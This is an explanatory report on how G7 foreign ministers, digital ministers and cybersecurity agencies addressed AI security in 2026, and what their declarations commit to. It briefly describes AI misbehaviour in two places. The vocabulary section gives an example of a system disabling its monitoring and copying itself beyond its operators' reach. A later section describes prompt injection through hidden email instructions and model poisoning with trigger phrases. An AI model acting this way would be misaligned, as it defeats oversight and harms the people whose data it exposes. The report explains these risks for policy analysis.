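# What the G7 foreign ministers said about AI security in Paris, November 2026

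## The G7 and the kinds of text it issues

The G7, or Group of Seven, is an informal forum in which Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy, with the European Union taking part. Its foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026 and issued a joint declaration. Much of it concerns wars and regional crises, but it also has a short passage on frontier AI models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Other parts of the G7 had already issued texts touching on AI in May, June and October that year. The texts differ in content, legal form and the strength of their promises, and readers who miss these differences will overestimate the weight of some of them.

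### Members and legal standing

The group grew out of the oil crisis of 1973. Six countries held the first summit at Rambouillet, near Paris, in November 1975, and Canada joined the following year. Russia belonged from the late 1990s, when the group was called the G8, until the other members suspended it in 2014 for annexing Crimea. In 2017 the seven had about a tenth of the world's people and just under a third of its economic output, according to *The 2018 G7 Summit* (Lazarou, 2018), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

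Accounts differ on whether the EU is a full member of the G7. Malay Mail (2026) explains that the EU attends every summit but does not count as one of the seven and does not hold the presidency. The European Council, however, described it as a full member with all the responsibilities of membership, in a note available as the G7 Information Centre's *Background Note and Facts about the EU's Role and Action* (2014). The EU's role has grown since the European Community first attended a summit in 1977, when it took part only on the few subjects over which it had exclusive powers. It has attended all the working sessions since 1981, and it hosted a summit in Brussels in June 2014 after the other leaders refused to go to Russia. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the EU at leaders' meetings, and the High Representative, its chief diplomat, represents it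 at foreign ministers' meetings.

Nothing the G7 issues is legally binding. According to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *France's action in the G7* (2025), the group has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. It cannot pass a law or fine anyone, and no court hears complaints that a member broke a promise. A promise takes effect only when each government carries it out at home or presses for it in other international bodies. A G7 text on AI therefore puts no duty on any company unless a government legislates or the company volunteers.

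Lazarou nevertheless describes the communiqué of a leaders' summit as politically binding, meaning that a government that ignores it must answer to the other members and to its own critics. She adds that compliance is high, particularly on trade and energy. Scholars have disagreed about how binding such texts are. The G7 Research Group's *G7 Governance* contrasts Defarges, who thought the communiqué reflected "a soft consensus", with Whyman, who considered it a binding statement. Both were writing about leaders' summits, where the political stakes are highest. High compliance on trade and energy is also weak evidence of compliance on AI.

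### The presidency and the tracks

One member holds the presidency each calendar year: Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The G7 has no secretariat, so the presidency hosts the summit, arranges and pays for the lower-level meetings, sets the priorities, drafts the texts and decides which outside countries to invite. The leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, then negotiate the wording. A presidency can therefore put AI on the agenda alone, but the other six members and the EU must agree to any joint wording about it.

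France divided its 2026 G7 presidency into seven ministerial tracks, with almost sixty working groups under them. The tracks cover foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, the digital sector, the environment and home affairs. Each track's technical work informs the leaders' discussions at the annual summit, according to the French Treasury's *France’s G7 Presidency in 2026*.

Several G7 tracks deal with AI, and the digital ministers cover the most ground. The G7 (2026) *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology*, which they agreed in Paris on 29 May, covers secure AI, small firms' use of AI, open models and AI's energy use. Members' cybersecurity agencies work together in a Cyber Working Group, which in 2026 dealt with AI, small firms, telecoms and post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers). The digital ministers drew on its results. Foreign ministers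 discuss AI as a matter of international security, alongside other issues such as Ukraine and Iran.

The leaders rank above all of these and can assign work to any of them. At their summit in Évian in June 2026, they said they would have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

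Different officials negotiate in each track. If the May and November texts use different words for what looks like the same thing, the policy may have changed, or the wording may differ only because diplomats wrote one text and digital-ministry staff the other.

### Joint declarations and chair's statements

All the members negotiate and agree to a joint declaration. The presidency issues a chair's statement in its own name, and the other members need not endorse every phrase. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that archives the G7's documents, makes the same distinction when it counts summit documents. It reserves "communiqué" for texts that all the leaders negotiated and accepted by consensus, and "chair's summary" for those in which the chair may express views that some participants did not share. The titles are used less consistently (communiqué, declaration, leaders'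 statement), so it is safer to check in whose name a text was issued. The November text opens with "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers" and lists all seven countries and the High Representative.

Canada's summary of a September 2018 meeting of environment ministers shows how a chair handles disagreement. According to National Observer's *What is the difference between "many ministers" and "several ministers"?*, the Canadian hosts wrote that "many ministers" had stressed the existential threat from climate change, and attributed other points to "several ministers". This wording implies that support was less than unanimous without identifying who withheld it.

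A chair's statement alone, though, is poor evidence that members failed to agree on a text. According to the G7 Research Group, Bill Graham, the Canadian host of the foreign ministers' 2002 meeting at Whistler, chose one because his American counterpart, Colin Powell, had lost patience the year before with the time ministers spent drafting a consensus text. The leaders issued no negotiated communiqué at five consecutive summits, from 2002 to 2006. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, knew of no summit at which leaders had prepared a declaration, failed to agree on it and issued a chair's summary instead. Her count ends in May 2017 and excludes ministers' meetings, so it cannot rule out a later failure or one among ministers.

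The digital ministers met again, online, on 20 October 2026, and this time their discussion of AI security produced a chair's statement, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). As chair, France could include points that not every member would have signed, but the term "chair's statement" doesn't show whether any member objected.

The verbs in an agreed text show how far the members were willing to go. In the Ukraine part of their declaration, the G7 (2026) foreign ministers "acknowledged the need" to address Ukraine's financing for 2027 and beyond, "discussed" increasing the pressure on Russia's war economy, and "decided to step up" financial and material support for the winter. Acknowledging (or recognising) a need means accepting that it exists, without promising anything. "Discussed" means only that the ministers talked about the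 subject, perhaps without finishing. Only the decision is a commitment that Ukrainian officials can follow up on.

The digital ministers' declaration of May has the same gradations for AI. The ministers "recognize" that malicious actors may misuse AI systems. They "will initiate discussions" on making AI risk assessments easier to compare, a promise that can be checked but leaves the result open. They are also "committed to powering AI now and in the future", which is the strongest wording of the three, but the aim is so broad that hardly any conduct would breach it. A commitment is worth most when it comes with a date, a sum of money or a named body that has to do the work.

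### The vocabulary of AI risk

"Frontier model" has no fixed threshold in ordinary use. It refers to whichever general models are the most capable at the time, so a government's promise to watch frontier models covers different models as developers release new ones.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI model for attacks, crime or weapons, such as a gang that has a model write code to break into a hospital's computers. Loss of control is harm that arises because an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. For example, a system might switch off its monitoring software during a long task and copy itself to machines its operators cannot reach. A developer can limit misuse by screening customers and training the model to refuse certain requests. Those steps don't help much against loss of control, which calls for testing before release and a reliable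 way to shut the system down.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials, and CBRNE adds explosives. The terms come from arms control and civil defence. In discussions of AI, they refer to one kind of misuse, in which a model gives someone expertise they would otherwise lack to make or obtain such a weapon. G7 texts do not always include every category. In May, the digital ministers referred to chemical, biological and radiological capabilities but left out nuclear ones.

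AI security mostly means protection against attackers and misuse. AI safety is broader and also covers accidents, design flaws and loss of control. The theft of a trained model's files is a security problem, while a model recommending a dangerous drug dose to a doctor is a safety problem, because no one is attacking or misusing the model.

Officials do not consistently distinguish AI safety from AI security. In their May declaration, the digital ministers used the heading "Promoting Secure AI" for a passage on risks that included design flaws, which can cause harm without an attacker, as well as cybersecurity vulnerabilities and misuse. The British government's web page for the same declaration, G7 (2026), lists the topic as "AI safety". Both words also appear in the title of Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a separate, non-G7 declaration that the Dutch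 government put online on 10 November. Its opening sentence is about AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". So when ministers "stress security", the word alone does little to show which dangers they mean. Any list of dangers that follows is a better guide.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7's standing work on AI is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the leaders set up in 2023 under Japan's presidency. On 30 October that year, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and told their ministers to complete a wider framework by the end of the year. The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed that framework on 1 December. Its four parts are the principles, the code, a set of joint projects on topics such as countering disinformation, and a report on generative AI by the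 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that does much of the G7's research.

Under the eleven principles, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, before and after release, and look for vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse once the system is on the market. They should publish what the system can and cannot do, share information about incidents with governments, researchers and other companies, and disclose their policies for managing risk. The sixth principle, the closest to security in the narrow sense, covers physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. The remaining principles concern watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content, research on risks, the use of AI for problems such as climate change and disease, international technical standards, and the protection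 of personal data and intellectual property. In December the ministers extended all eleven, where relevant, to everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks.

The code of conduct covers the same ground in a voluntary list of recommended actions for developers. The ministers "call on" companies to commit to it, but they attached no penalty for companies that decline or that sign up and do nothing. They also described the code as a living document, open to revision as the technology changes.

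In 2023 outsiders had no regular way to find out what a company that endorsed the code was doing about it. That December the ministers said they would develop a proposal for monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD, which led to the reporting framework under the Italian and Canadian presidencies. A company answers a questionnaire about how it manages the risks the code covers, and the OECD publishes the answers. The G7 calls this a reporting framework, and it gives readers each company's account of itself. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs overstates it by describing it as a mechanism to certify AI companies that successfully apply the code. By May 2026 there was a revised version, which the digital ministers commended, and a Friends Group of governments that support the process, many of them outside the G7.

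## What the foreign ministers said about frontier AI in Paris

The Paris meeting ended in a joint declaration rather than a chair's summary, and the United States and the EU's High Representative joined it. The governments published it on 11 November under slightly different titles. Britain and Germany call it a joint declaration, Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement following the G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Paris* (2026) uses "joint statement", and the French foreign ministry's page uses both terms. The difference doesn't matter, because every copy opens in the name of all the ministers.

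American agreement matters more on AI than on most subjects because several of the largest developers of frontier models are American companies, and no other G7 government can pass laws governing them in the United States. Only some G7 governments signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French president's office published online on the evening of 9 November.

The English copies of the declaration differ in wording. In the paragraph on peace talks, the British copy refers to the future security "of Europe", while the German copy has "in Europe". The meaning is the same, but the slip is a reason not to base an argument on a single word in any one copy.

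### The passage on frontier models

The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 condensed the short AI passage into two sentences in *G7外相がパリで共同宣言 中国の対ロ支援を非難、台湾東方の活動に懸念 拉致の即時解決も要求* (2026), working from its own translation of the English text published by the French ministry. The article is good evidence of which subjects the ministers covered, but as a summary of a translation it is poor evidence of the exact verbs they chose, and much of a G7 text's meaning depends on its verbs.

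According to that summary, the ministers acknowledged that frontier models offer scientific and economic opportunities, then warned that malicious actors could misuse them. In that order, the two points treat the technology as welcome and certain users as the danger. It would be hard to argue from that position for limits on how capable the models may become.

The malicious actors are both state actors, such as intelligence services and weapons laboratories, and non-state actors, such as criminal gangs, terrorist cells and individuals with a grievance. The defences against them differ. A company that sells access to its model can close a gang's account, but a hostile government can train its own model, steal another developer's model files, or download an openly published model and run it on its own computers, where no company screens the requests.

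Foreign ministries can respond to hostile governments with measures such as sanctions and public attribution, in which one government formally blames another for an act. The ministers used attribution elsewhere in the same declaration. They condemned China for supplying Russia with weapons, military training and components with both civilian and military uses. They also recognised Britain's finding that Iran was involved in an incident on 27 September at RAF Fairford, an air base in England, and repeated their concern about North Korea's cryptocurrency theft and other cybercrime.

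The ministers blamed no government in the AI passage, as far as the summary shows. The evidence is firmer for China, because 日本時事新聞 reports that the whole declaration names it only in the sections on Ukraine and Taiwan. The warning about state actors therefore leaves readers to decide which states the ministers meant. This makes the warning easier for eight parties to agree on but less useful as a deterrent.

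The ministers listed cyberattacks, crime, and the acquisition or strengthening of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) capabilities. In a cyberattack, a frontier model can search software for flaws and write the code that exploits them. "Crime" is much vaguer and could cover anything from voice-cloning fraud to help with money laundering.

The summary distinguishes acquiring a weapons capability from strengthening one. An amateur group acquires a capability when a model supplies expertise that its members lack. A government that already runs a weapons programme would use a model to strengthen it, for instance to solve a production problem faster than its own scientists could. Since the ministers had mentioned state actors, their concern extends to established programmes as well as newcomers. Including explosives widens the list further, because bombs take far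 less skill and equipment to make than the other weapons on it.

The ministers warned that malicious actors could misuse frontier models, but the summary includes no case of anyone having done so. By contrast, they accused North Korea of having already carried out the cryptocurrency thefts.

### What the ministers undertook to do

The summary's only commitment is to continue discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels, with no deadline, funding or new body. A government could meet it just by sending an official to the next meeting. The same ministers made a firm decision on winter aid for Ukraine, so they were willing to use stronger language when they had something to commit.

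The Hiroshima AI Process is also poorly suited to half of the problem. Its voluntary code of conduct could help against gangs and lone attackers who rely on commercial models, since developers who follow it watch for misuse, but it cannot influence a hostile state that builds or steals its own model. The "other channels" might fill that gap if they include forums on arms control or sanctions, but the summary does not identify them.

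The summary does not mention loss of control. Every danger it lists starts with a person or a government that intends harm. It also omits design flaws, which the digital ministers had mentioned in May. The full passage may still mention loss of control, since a two-sentence summary can drop a subordinate clause. But an editor who kept all five kinds of weapon would probably have kept a separate warning about AI that people cannot stop.

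The ministers may have focused on misuse because foreign ministries routinely deal with hostile actors, so the omission of loss of control doesn't necessarily mean that they dismissed the risk. Still, the declaration can be cited only in support of action against misuse, which doesn't help a government that wants the G7 to address loss of control.

The summary also doesn't mention any duty on companies. It refers to the voluntary code indirectly, through the Hiroshima AI Process. On 12 November, the text put no new pressure on developers who had declined to follow the code on 8 November.

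### The headline about security

Most of the coverage led with subjects other than AI. Nippon.com headlined its article *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026). 日本時事新聞 led with China's help for Russia, Chinese activity east of Taiwan and North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens, and none of the three key points at the top of its article was about AI.

On 11 November, a Turkish news site published Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), whose title means that the G7 foreign ministers underlined security in AI governance.

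The ministers wrote about misuse, so "security" is a fair word for their subject. The Turkish word *güvenlik* in the headline can mean either safety or security. "AI safety" would lead an English reader to expect accidents and runaway systems, and neither news site mentions these.

The word "governance" in the headline is harder to defend. Haberler reports that the ministers stressed the need to strengthen security in governance. 日本時事新聞 doesn't report this, although the two accounts agree about malicious actors, cyberattacks and crime. The declaration may contain a phrase on secure governance that the Japanese editors left out, or Haberler may have interpreted the promise of further talks this way. Neither site reports a rule, a testing requirement or an oversight body through which the ministers would strengthen security. A more accurate headline would have been that the ministers warned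 about the misuse of frontier AI and agreed to keep discussing it.

The verb "underlined" also suggests a prominence that the subject did not have in Paris.

### One heading of seventeen

The declaration has 17 headings, and frontier models come 16th. The first eight cover places: Ukraine, the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific, Sudan, the Horn of Africa, Haiti, Cuba and Venezuela. The Middle East section covers Iran, Yemen, Lebanon, Gaza and Syria. The other nine cover subjects, starting with UN reform and ending with economic security and critical minerals.

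What the ministers did under each heading is a better measure of its importance than its position, so being 16th does not by itself make a subject unimportant. The ministers put regional crises first and themes afterwards, and economic security, which comes last, has more mechanisms supporting it than almost any other theme.

| Heading | What the ministers reported or agreed |
|---|---|
| Food security and nutrition | The G7 raised $2.5 billion in international funding in 2026 in response to the Middle East crisis |
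| Maritime and port security | Launch of a port network against drug smuggling, with Brazil and South Korea; stronger protection for undersea cables and energy facilities |
| Satellite infrastructure | Encouragement to share information about incidents and to cooperate on recovery exercises |
| Frontier models | Further discussion through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels |
| Economic security and critical minerals | Support for expanding a minerals production alliance and for a platform that coordinates responses to economic coercion |

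*Source: 日本時事新聞*

The passage on satellites is the most useful comparison. Private companies largely build and run satellites too, and the ministers set no binding rules for them either. But they described the parts that need protection, from the satellites to ground stations, control centres, land networks and power supplies, and they pointed to work that officials can start on. The summary contains nothing that specific on AI, such as a request that governments tell one another when they catch someone using a frontier model in an attack.

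### AI in the foreign ministers' earlier texts

The foreign ministers' earlier meetings had other priorities. Their November 2025 statement from Niagara, Canada, covers the conflict in eastern Congo, migration and maritime security, among other subjects. The G7 (2026) statement of 27 March, from the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay near Paris, opens with Iran and the effects of the conflict on civilians and infrastructure.

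France had planned a wider discussion in March. According to France Diplomatie's *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting of G7 Member States at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay* (2026), France introduced the meeting as a step in preparing the G7's response to geopolitical issues before the Évian summit and mentioned hybrid threats as part of the background. The agenda in France Diplomatie's *G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in Vaux-de-Cernay* listed drug trafficking, terrorist financing and supplies of critical minerals under a heading for threats that cut across regions. None of those items is about AI, but this does not prove that the ministers ignored it at either meeting, so the evidence does not establish that the Paris passage was their first on the subject.

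Two items from those meetings show that a modest promise can lead to further action. At Niagara the ministers committed to taking up migration "at a future G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting", and a year later the Paris declaration had a heading on forced displacement, a closely related subject. In March the French agenda called for a task force to work on a network of ports against drug trafficking, and in November the ministers launched one. But in both cases the foreign ministers kept the subject on their own agenda. For AI, the only forum the summary names is one that the digital ministers have largely developed.

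### Barrot's call for new coordination

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister and host of the meeting, told reporters on 10 November that the G7 had discussed AI, and he called for a new form of coordination on it that would include foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026). The site's summary does not explain how this would work, or whether Barrot meant a standing group, regular joint meetings with the digital ministers, or only a place for diplomats in existing talks.

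There is a reasonable case for his request. If states may use frontier models to improve their weapons or attack one another's networks, part of the response falls to the officials who negotiate arms control and impose sanctions. Digital ministries have contacts with developers and understand the technology better, but they do not usually handle confrontations with foreign governments. The argument against it is that the G7 already deals with AI in several tracks, and another group could repeat their work or give each ministry a reason to wait for the others.

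Judging by both news sites' reports, the declaration published the next day did not create the coordination that Barrot wanted. Another member may have blocked the proposal, but Barrot may instead have made it too late for the negotiators to add it to the text, or thought the reference to other channels left enough room to pursue it. France can press the idea as chair until the end of December, and the United States will then decide whether to keep it on the agenda.

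## The digital ministers and cybersecurity agencies in May 2026

The G7's digital ministers had agreed a longer text on the risks of AI five months before Barrot asked for foreign ministers to help coordinate on it. They met on 29 May 2026 at Bercy, the French finance ministry's headquarters in Paris. The members' cybersecurity agencies had met in Paris two days earlier and drawn up their own declaration.

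Officials did most of the negotiating before the ministers arrived. According to the French government's press kit, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the digital ministries held four working meetings from February onwards, the last ending on 27 May. The timetable for the ministers' meeting set aside 70 minutes for AI security and ten minutes for adopting the declaration. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, hosted the meeting, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, represented the United States. Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland sent guests, but only the G7 ministers issued the declaration.

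### Faulty systems and malicious users

The ministers began the section "Promoting Secure AI" with the gains they expected in productivity, public services, science and healthcare. They then recognised that risks can come from AI systems themselves and from people who misuse them.

The G7 ministers wrote that AI systems may "introduce and be subject to certain risks", and gave design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as examples. A system introduces a risk when its faults can hurt others. For instance, a program that ranks hospital patients by urgency might rank one group too low because it learned from records in which doctors underrated that group's symptoms. Systems are also subject to risks because people can attack them, as when an attacker hides instructions in an email to make an AI agent forward confidential files.

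The ministers wrote "for example", so their sentence could also cover loss of control, but they did not mention it. The French drafters can hardly have forgotten it, since French officials noted in the press kit that the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England, the first international summit on AI risk, had identified loss of control as a potential danger. The officials left it out of the dangers they wanted the G7 to recognise in 2026.

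The ministers listed malicious cyber activities and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities as forms of misuse. They left out nuclear weapons and explosives, both of which the foreign ministers included in November. Omitting explosives is slightly odd. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the best-known kind, the "dirty bomb", does so with ordinary explosives. The French press kit, dated the same day as the declaration, lists explosives but not nuclear weapons. France may have tried and failed to have explosives included in the declaration, or the kit may follow an older draft.

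French officials had also wanted the G7 to recognise that people can use AI-generated content for disinformation. The ministers did not use the word "disinformation" in the declaration, but they mentioned synthetic content used to "deceive and defraud" and, in the part on protecting minors, sexual deepfakes.

The French officials argued that governments must identify and name these risks before they can deal with them together. This is a fair defence of a passage that imposes no duties, because governments that disagree about whether a model can help someone make a weapon are unlikely to agree on how to test for it. But recognising that AI "may be misused" is a small step, since every G7 member had already signed the declarations on AI safety at the Seoul summit in 2024.

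### The "pro-innovation approach"

The ministers said that sustaining trust in AI requires governments that understand advanced AI, technologies that build resilience, and "a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks". They did not define "pro-innovation", but an official could reasonably take it as a reason to prefer measures that don't delay products, such as voluntary reporting, over licences or limits on release.

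The phrase rests on an argument that people will use AI only if they trust it, so managing its risks also helps to spread it. This works quite well for everyday faults. A hospital that catches its software misjudging patients will stop paying for it, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix the fault. The argument is weaker for weapons. A model that could help a skilled amateur produce a dangerous pathogen may work perfectly for ordinary customers, who would have no reason to distrust it until someone carried out an attack. Trust alone gives the developer little reason to pay for safeguards against such misuse.

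In the press kit, French officials wrote that the EU's binding AI law should have influence beyond Europe, so that nobody gains an advantage from looser rules elsewhere. They also wanted the G7 to treat AI security as a global common good. Neither idea is in the declaration.

It isn't clear which members objected, or whether France pressed either idea to the end. The United States was the hardest member to persuade on energy, and it had stayed out of the joint declaration at France's AI summit in 2025, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*. American agreement to a passage naming weapons and cyberattacks therefore had some value for France, even though the surrounding wording was mild.

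### Evaluation and information sharing

The most definite promise in "Promoting Secure AI" is to start discussions, under France's presidency, on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to understand and compare. The presidency ends on 31 December 2026, which gives the promise an implicit deadline. The OECD is to take part, along with members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that study how to test advanced models.

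That network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members later met in Seoul and wrote a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

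Developers' risk ratings can be hard to compare. Suppose one developer rates its model a "medium" biological risk after asking it written questions, and another reports "low" after watching novices use its model to plan laboratory work. A government cannot tell from the two labels which model is more dangerous. Shared definitions and similar tests would help, and the network's members are well placed to suggest them.

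However, the ministers did not ask developers to let governments test models before release, nor did they agree on a level of risk at which a developer should withhold a model. They wanted governments to be "equipped with an understanding of advanced AI" but did not explain how governments would get it. They also tied their discussions to "promoting innovation and driving adoption of AI", so even the work on evaluation had a commercial purpose. The ministers discussed AI security again in an online meeting on 20 October.

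The ministers planned to continue talks among national experts about how to detect synthetic content. The talks may also improve the Meta-detector, a French tool that runs several detectors on the same item so that users, such as a fact-checker with a suspicious video, can compare the results. The ministers made no similar plan to tell one another about attacks in which criminals had used AI, or about dangerous abilities that government testers had found in a model. For that kind of risk information, they relied on what companies choose to publish through the Hiroshima AI Process.

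### The revised Hiroshima reports

The ministers called the revised Hiroshima reporting framework a key platform for making approaches to risk assessment, reporting and mitigation more coherent. The OECD (2026) had launched version 2.0 the day before, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The old questionnaire followed the eleven actions in the code of conduct. The new one distinguishes between companies that train models, companies that build applications on them and organisations that only use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also takes account of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

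In the declaration, the ministers cited "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. The numbers partly support this claim. The first round, which began in February 2025, produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and by the end of May 2026 more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version. But those pledges might not all lead to reports. The OECD encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, but they faced no penalty for missing the date.

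The pledges also come from a mix of organisations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and Cohere as well as the Paris transport operator RATP, the online clothes shop Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, although they could still report without pledging. The OECD (2026) intended this breadth, explaining in its press release that the revision extends the framework beyond large model developers, with a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms.

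For the dangers the ministers listed, the total number of reports matters far less than the depth of those from the handful of developers that can test frontier models at the source. A clothes shop's account of its chatbot may be useful to other shops, but it has almost no bearing on whether a frontier model can help someone make a chemical weapon.

The ministers also welcomed the action plan that the Friends Group's members announced in Tokyo in March. The plan consists of voluntary initiatives that the members undertake over a year, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The G7 governments took on no new obligation by welcoming it.

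### Openness, small firms and energy

The ministers had more to show on AI openness and small firms. They issued a shared vocabulary for openness, because some companies call a model "open source" when they have released only part of it. With the OECD, they also developed a questionnaire to help small firms judge whether they have the knowledge and systems to use AI. The declaration recognised that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids, but the press thought its treatment of energy was the weakest part. CP24 reported that the ministers had "only nodded" to AI's energy impact. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* attributed the lack of ambition on data centres to American reservations. Le Hénanff admitted that France would have liked to go further, but saw progress in the United States now accepting the need to discuss the subject.

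CP24 reported that the final text covered only energy consumption, which slightly overstates the text's weakness, since the ministers also referred repeatedly to natural resources. But they did not agree on any of the common methods France had wanted for measuring water use, metals and electronic waste. The energy passage of the published text has two stray closing brackets. These are probably left over from late bargaining, since negotiators put square brackets around words they have not yet settled.

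The work on openness is in tension with the warning about misuse, because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model) cannot take them back if people misuse them. The ministers mentioned managing "possible risks" from openness, but mostly because confusion about terms could weaken trust and slow adoption. They did not discuss whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

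### Growth in Montréal, security in Paris

Less than six months earlier, in Montréal, the G7 ministers had issued a declaration with an AI section headed "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" (G7, 2025). They wrote about productivity, skills, AI in public services and help for small firms, and did not mention malicious users of AI or weapons. They already used the stock phrase "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" and wanted AI to promote national security, but they did not explain what AI should be secure against.

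The Montréal talks covered security separately, but the focus was supply chains. The ministers dealt with semiconductors, medical supplies and the protection of research, and endorsed cybersecurity work on connected devices such as routers and cameras. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, described the year's G7 work as "concrete tools to help businesses compete" (The Quantum Insider, *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks*, 2025).

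The UK government's summaries of the two declarations show a shift in how AI was presented. The *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) lists the AI part of the Montréal text as "AI for growth", while the government's notice on the Paris text lists "AI safety" first and "AI adoption" second.

Security therefore gained ground on the agenda and in the dangers that ministers were willing to name, but much less in the documents they produced. The Japanese government's copy of the G7 declaration links to supporting documents on openness, tools for small firms, energy and resources, public procurement and the protection of minors, but to none devoted to the misuse or testing of AI. CP24 reported four annexes, one for each theme, but there is no security annex among the links. Much of the last paragraph under "Promoting Secure AI" is about cancer detection, partnerships with Africa and AI in government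 offices.

The ministers still supported growth. They developed the tool for small firms from work done under the Canadian presidency, and they justified secure AI as a foundation for innovation and adoption. In Montréal they had asked the OECD to help people understand the Hiroshima reports that companies had published. By May the OECD had also made the reports easier for small firms to write, which supports adoption at least as much as security.

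The shift happened largely because the chair changed. French officials wrote in the press kit that there had been consensus on AI security in 2023 and 2024, and that international discussions had since turned towards innovation. They set out to reverse this, and holding the presidency let them put security first on the agenda. If the emphasis depends on who holds the chair, it could change again when the United States takes over in January 2027.

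### Risks from AI and risks to AI

The cybersecurity agencies, writing as the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), said that attackers were already turning large language models into weapons, while the digital ministers wrote only that malicious actors "may" misuse AI. The agencies' claim deserves some weight because they deal with break-ins daily, although they gave no cases or figures to support it.

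The agencies distinguished the risks that advanced AI creates from the risks to the AI itself. Attackers create the first kind when they use AI to automate their work.

As risks to AI, the agencies listed three kinds of attack:

- In model poisoning, someone tampers with a model or its training data so that it misbehaves, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears.
- In a software supply chain compromise, an attacker plants malicious code in a component that other developers then build into their own products.
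- Data exfiltration is the theft of sensitive information, such as customer records that a company has connected to its AI assistant.

The agencies addressed security in its strict sense. They did not discuss chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control either. They were writing as cybersecurity specialists, and neither subject is part of their usual work.

Their recommendations were practical and mostly familiar. They called for international standards for securing models, basic cybersecurity measures "across the board", and faster repair of the most important flaws. Faster repair matters because a model that quickly finds flaws can help attackers break in as well as help a software company fix its product. The model may also find more flaws than a small technical team can fix, so the team has to start with those that would let an attacker do the most harm.

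The agencies also listed regulation, "as appropriate", alongside policies and guidance as a way to reduce the risks. This was hardly a call for new law, but it went further than the digital ministers' passage on secure AI. The agencies expected technology vendors to make their products secure from the start, since vendors can deal with flaws more easily than small firms such as shops or dental practices can. The European Commission (2026) pointed to a similar requirement in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products throughout their lifecycle. The Act's main duties for manufacturers apply only from December 2027. The Commission was also working on an action plan for AI and cybersecurity.

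The most concrete result on AI was a guide to the "software bill of materials", an inventory of the components in a program. For an AI system, the inventory can include the model and the datasets behind it. When researchers discover that a component is unsafe, an organisation with an inventory can check at once whether it uses that component. German and Italian officials negotiated the minimum contents of the inventory for AI systems. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's national cybersecurity agency, introduced the guide on 13 May and warned that the guide would probably need to change as the technology does.

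The working group presented the inventory as a way to reduce risks both to and from AI. It clearly helps with risks to AI, but a list of a model's components does very little to stop a criminal from using a sound model to write malicious code. The group did not ask AI developers to restrict access to models that are unusually good at hacking, or to tell the agencies before releasing one.

The declaration and ANSSI's English page for it (2026) are both dated 27 May, the day of the plenary. ANSSI's French list, *Publications internationales en co-portage*, gives the publication date as 8 June, the day the European Commission welcomed the text. The digital ministers could therefore draw on the agencies' work on 29 May, but the public probably didn't see the declaration until a week before the leaders met in Évian.

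The agencies planned a second meeting in the autumn to finish their work before the United States took over the group. In the meantime they turned to encryption, another of the group's subjects for the year. On 3 September they called on organisations to begin moving to post-quantum methods, according to ANSSI's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026).

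## The leaders at Évian in June 2026

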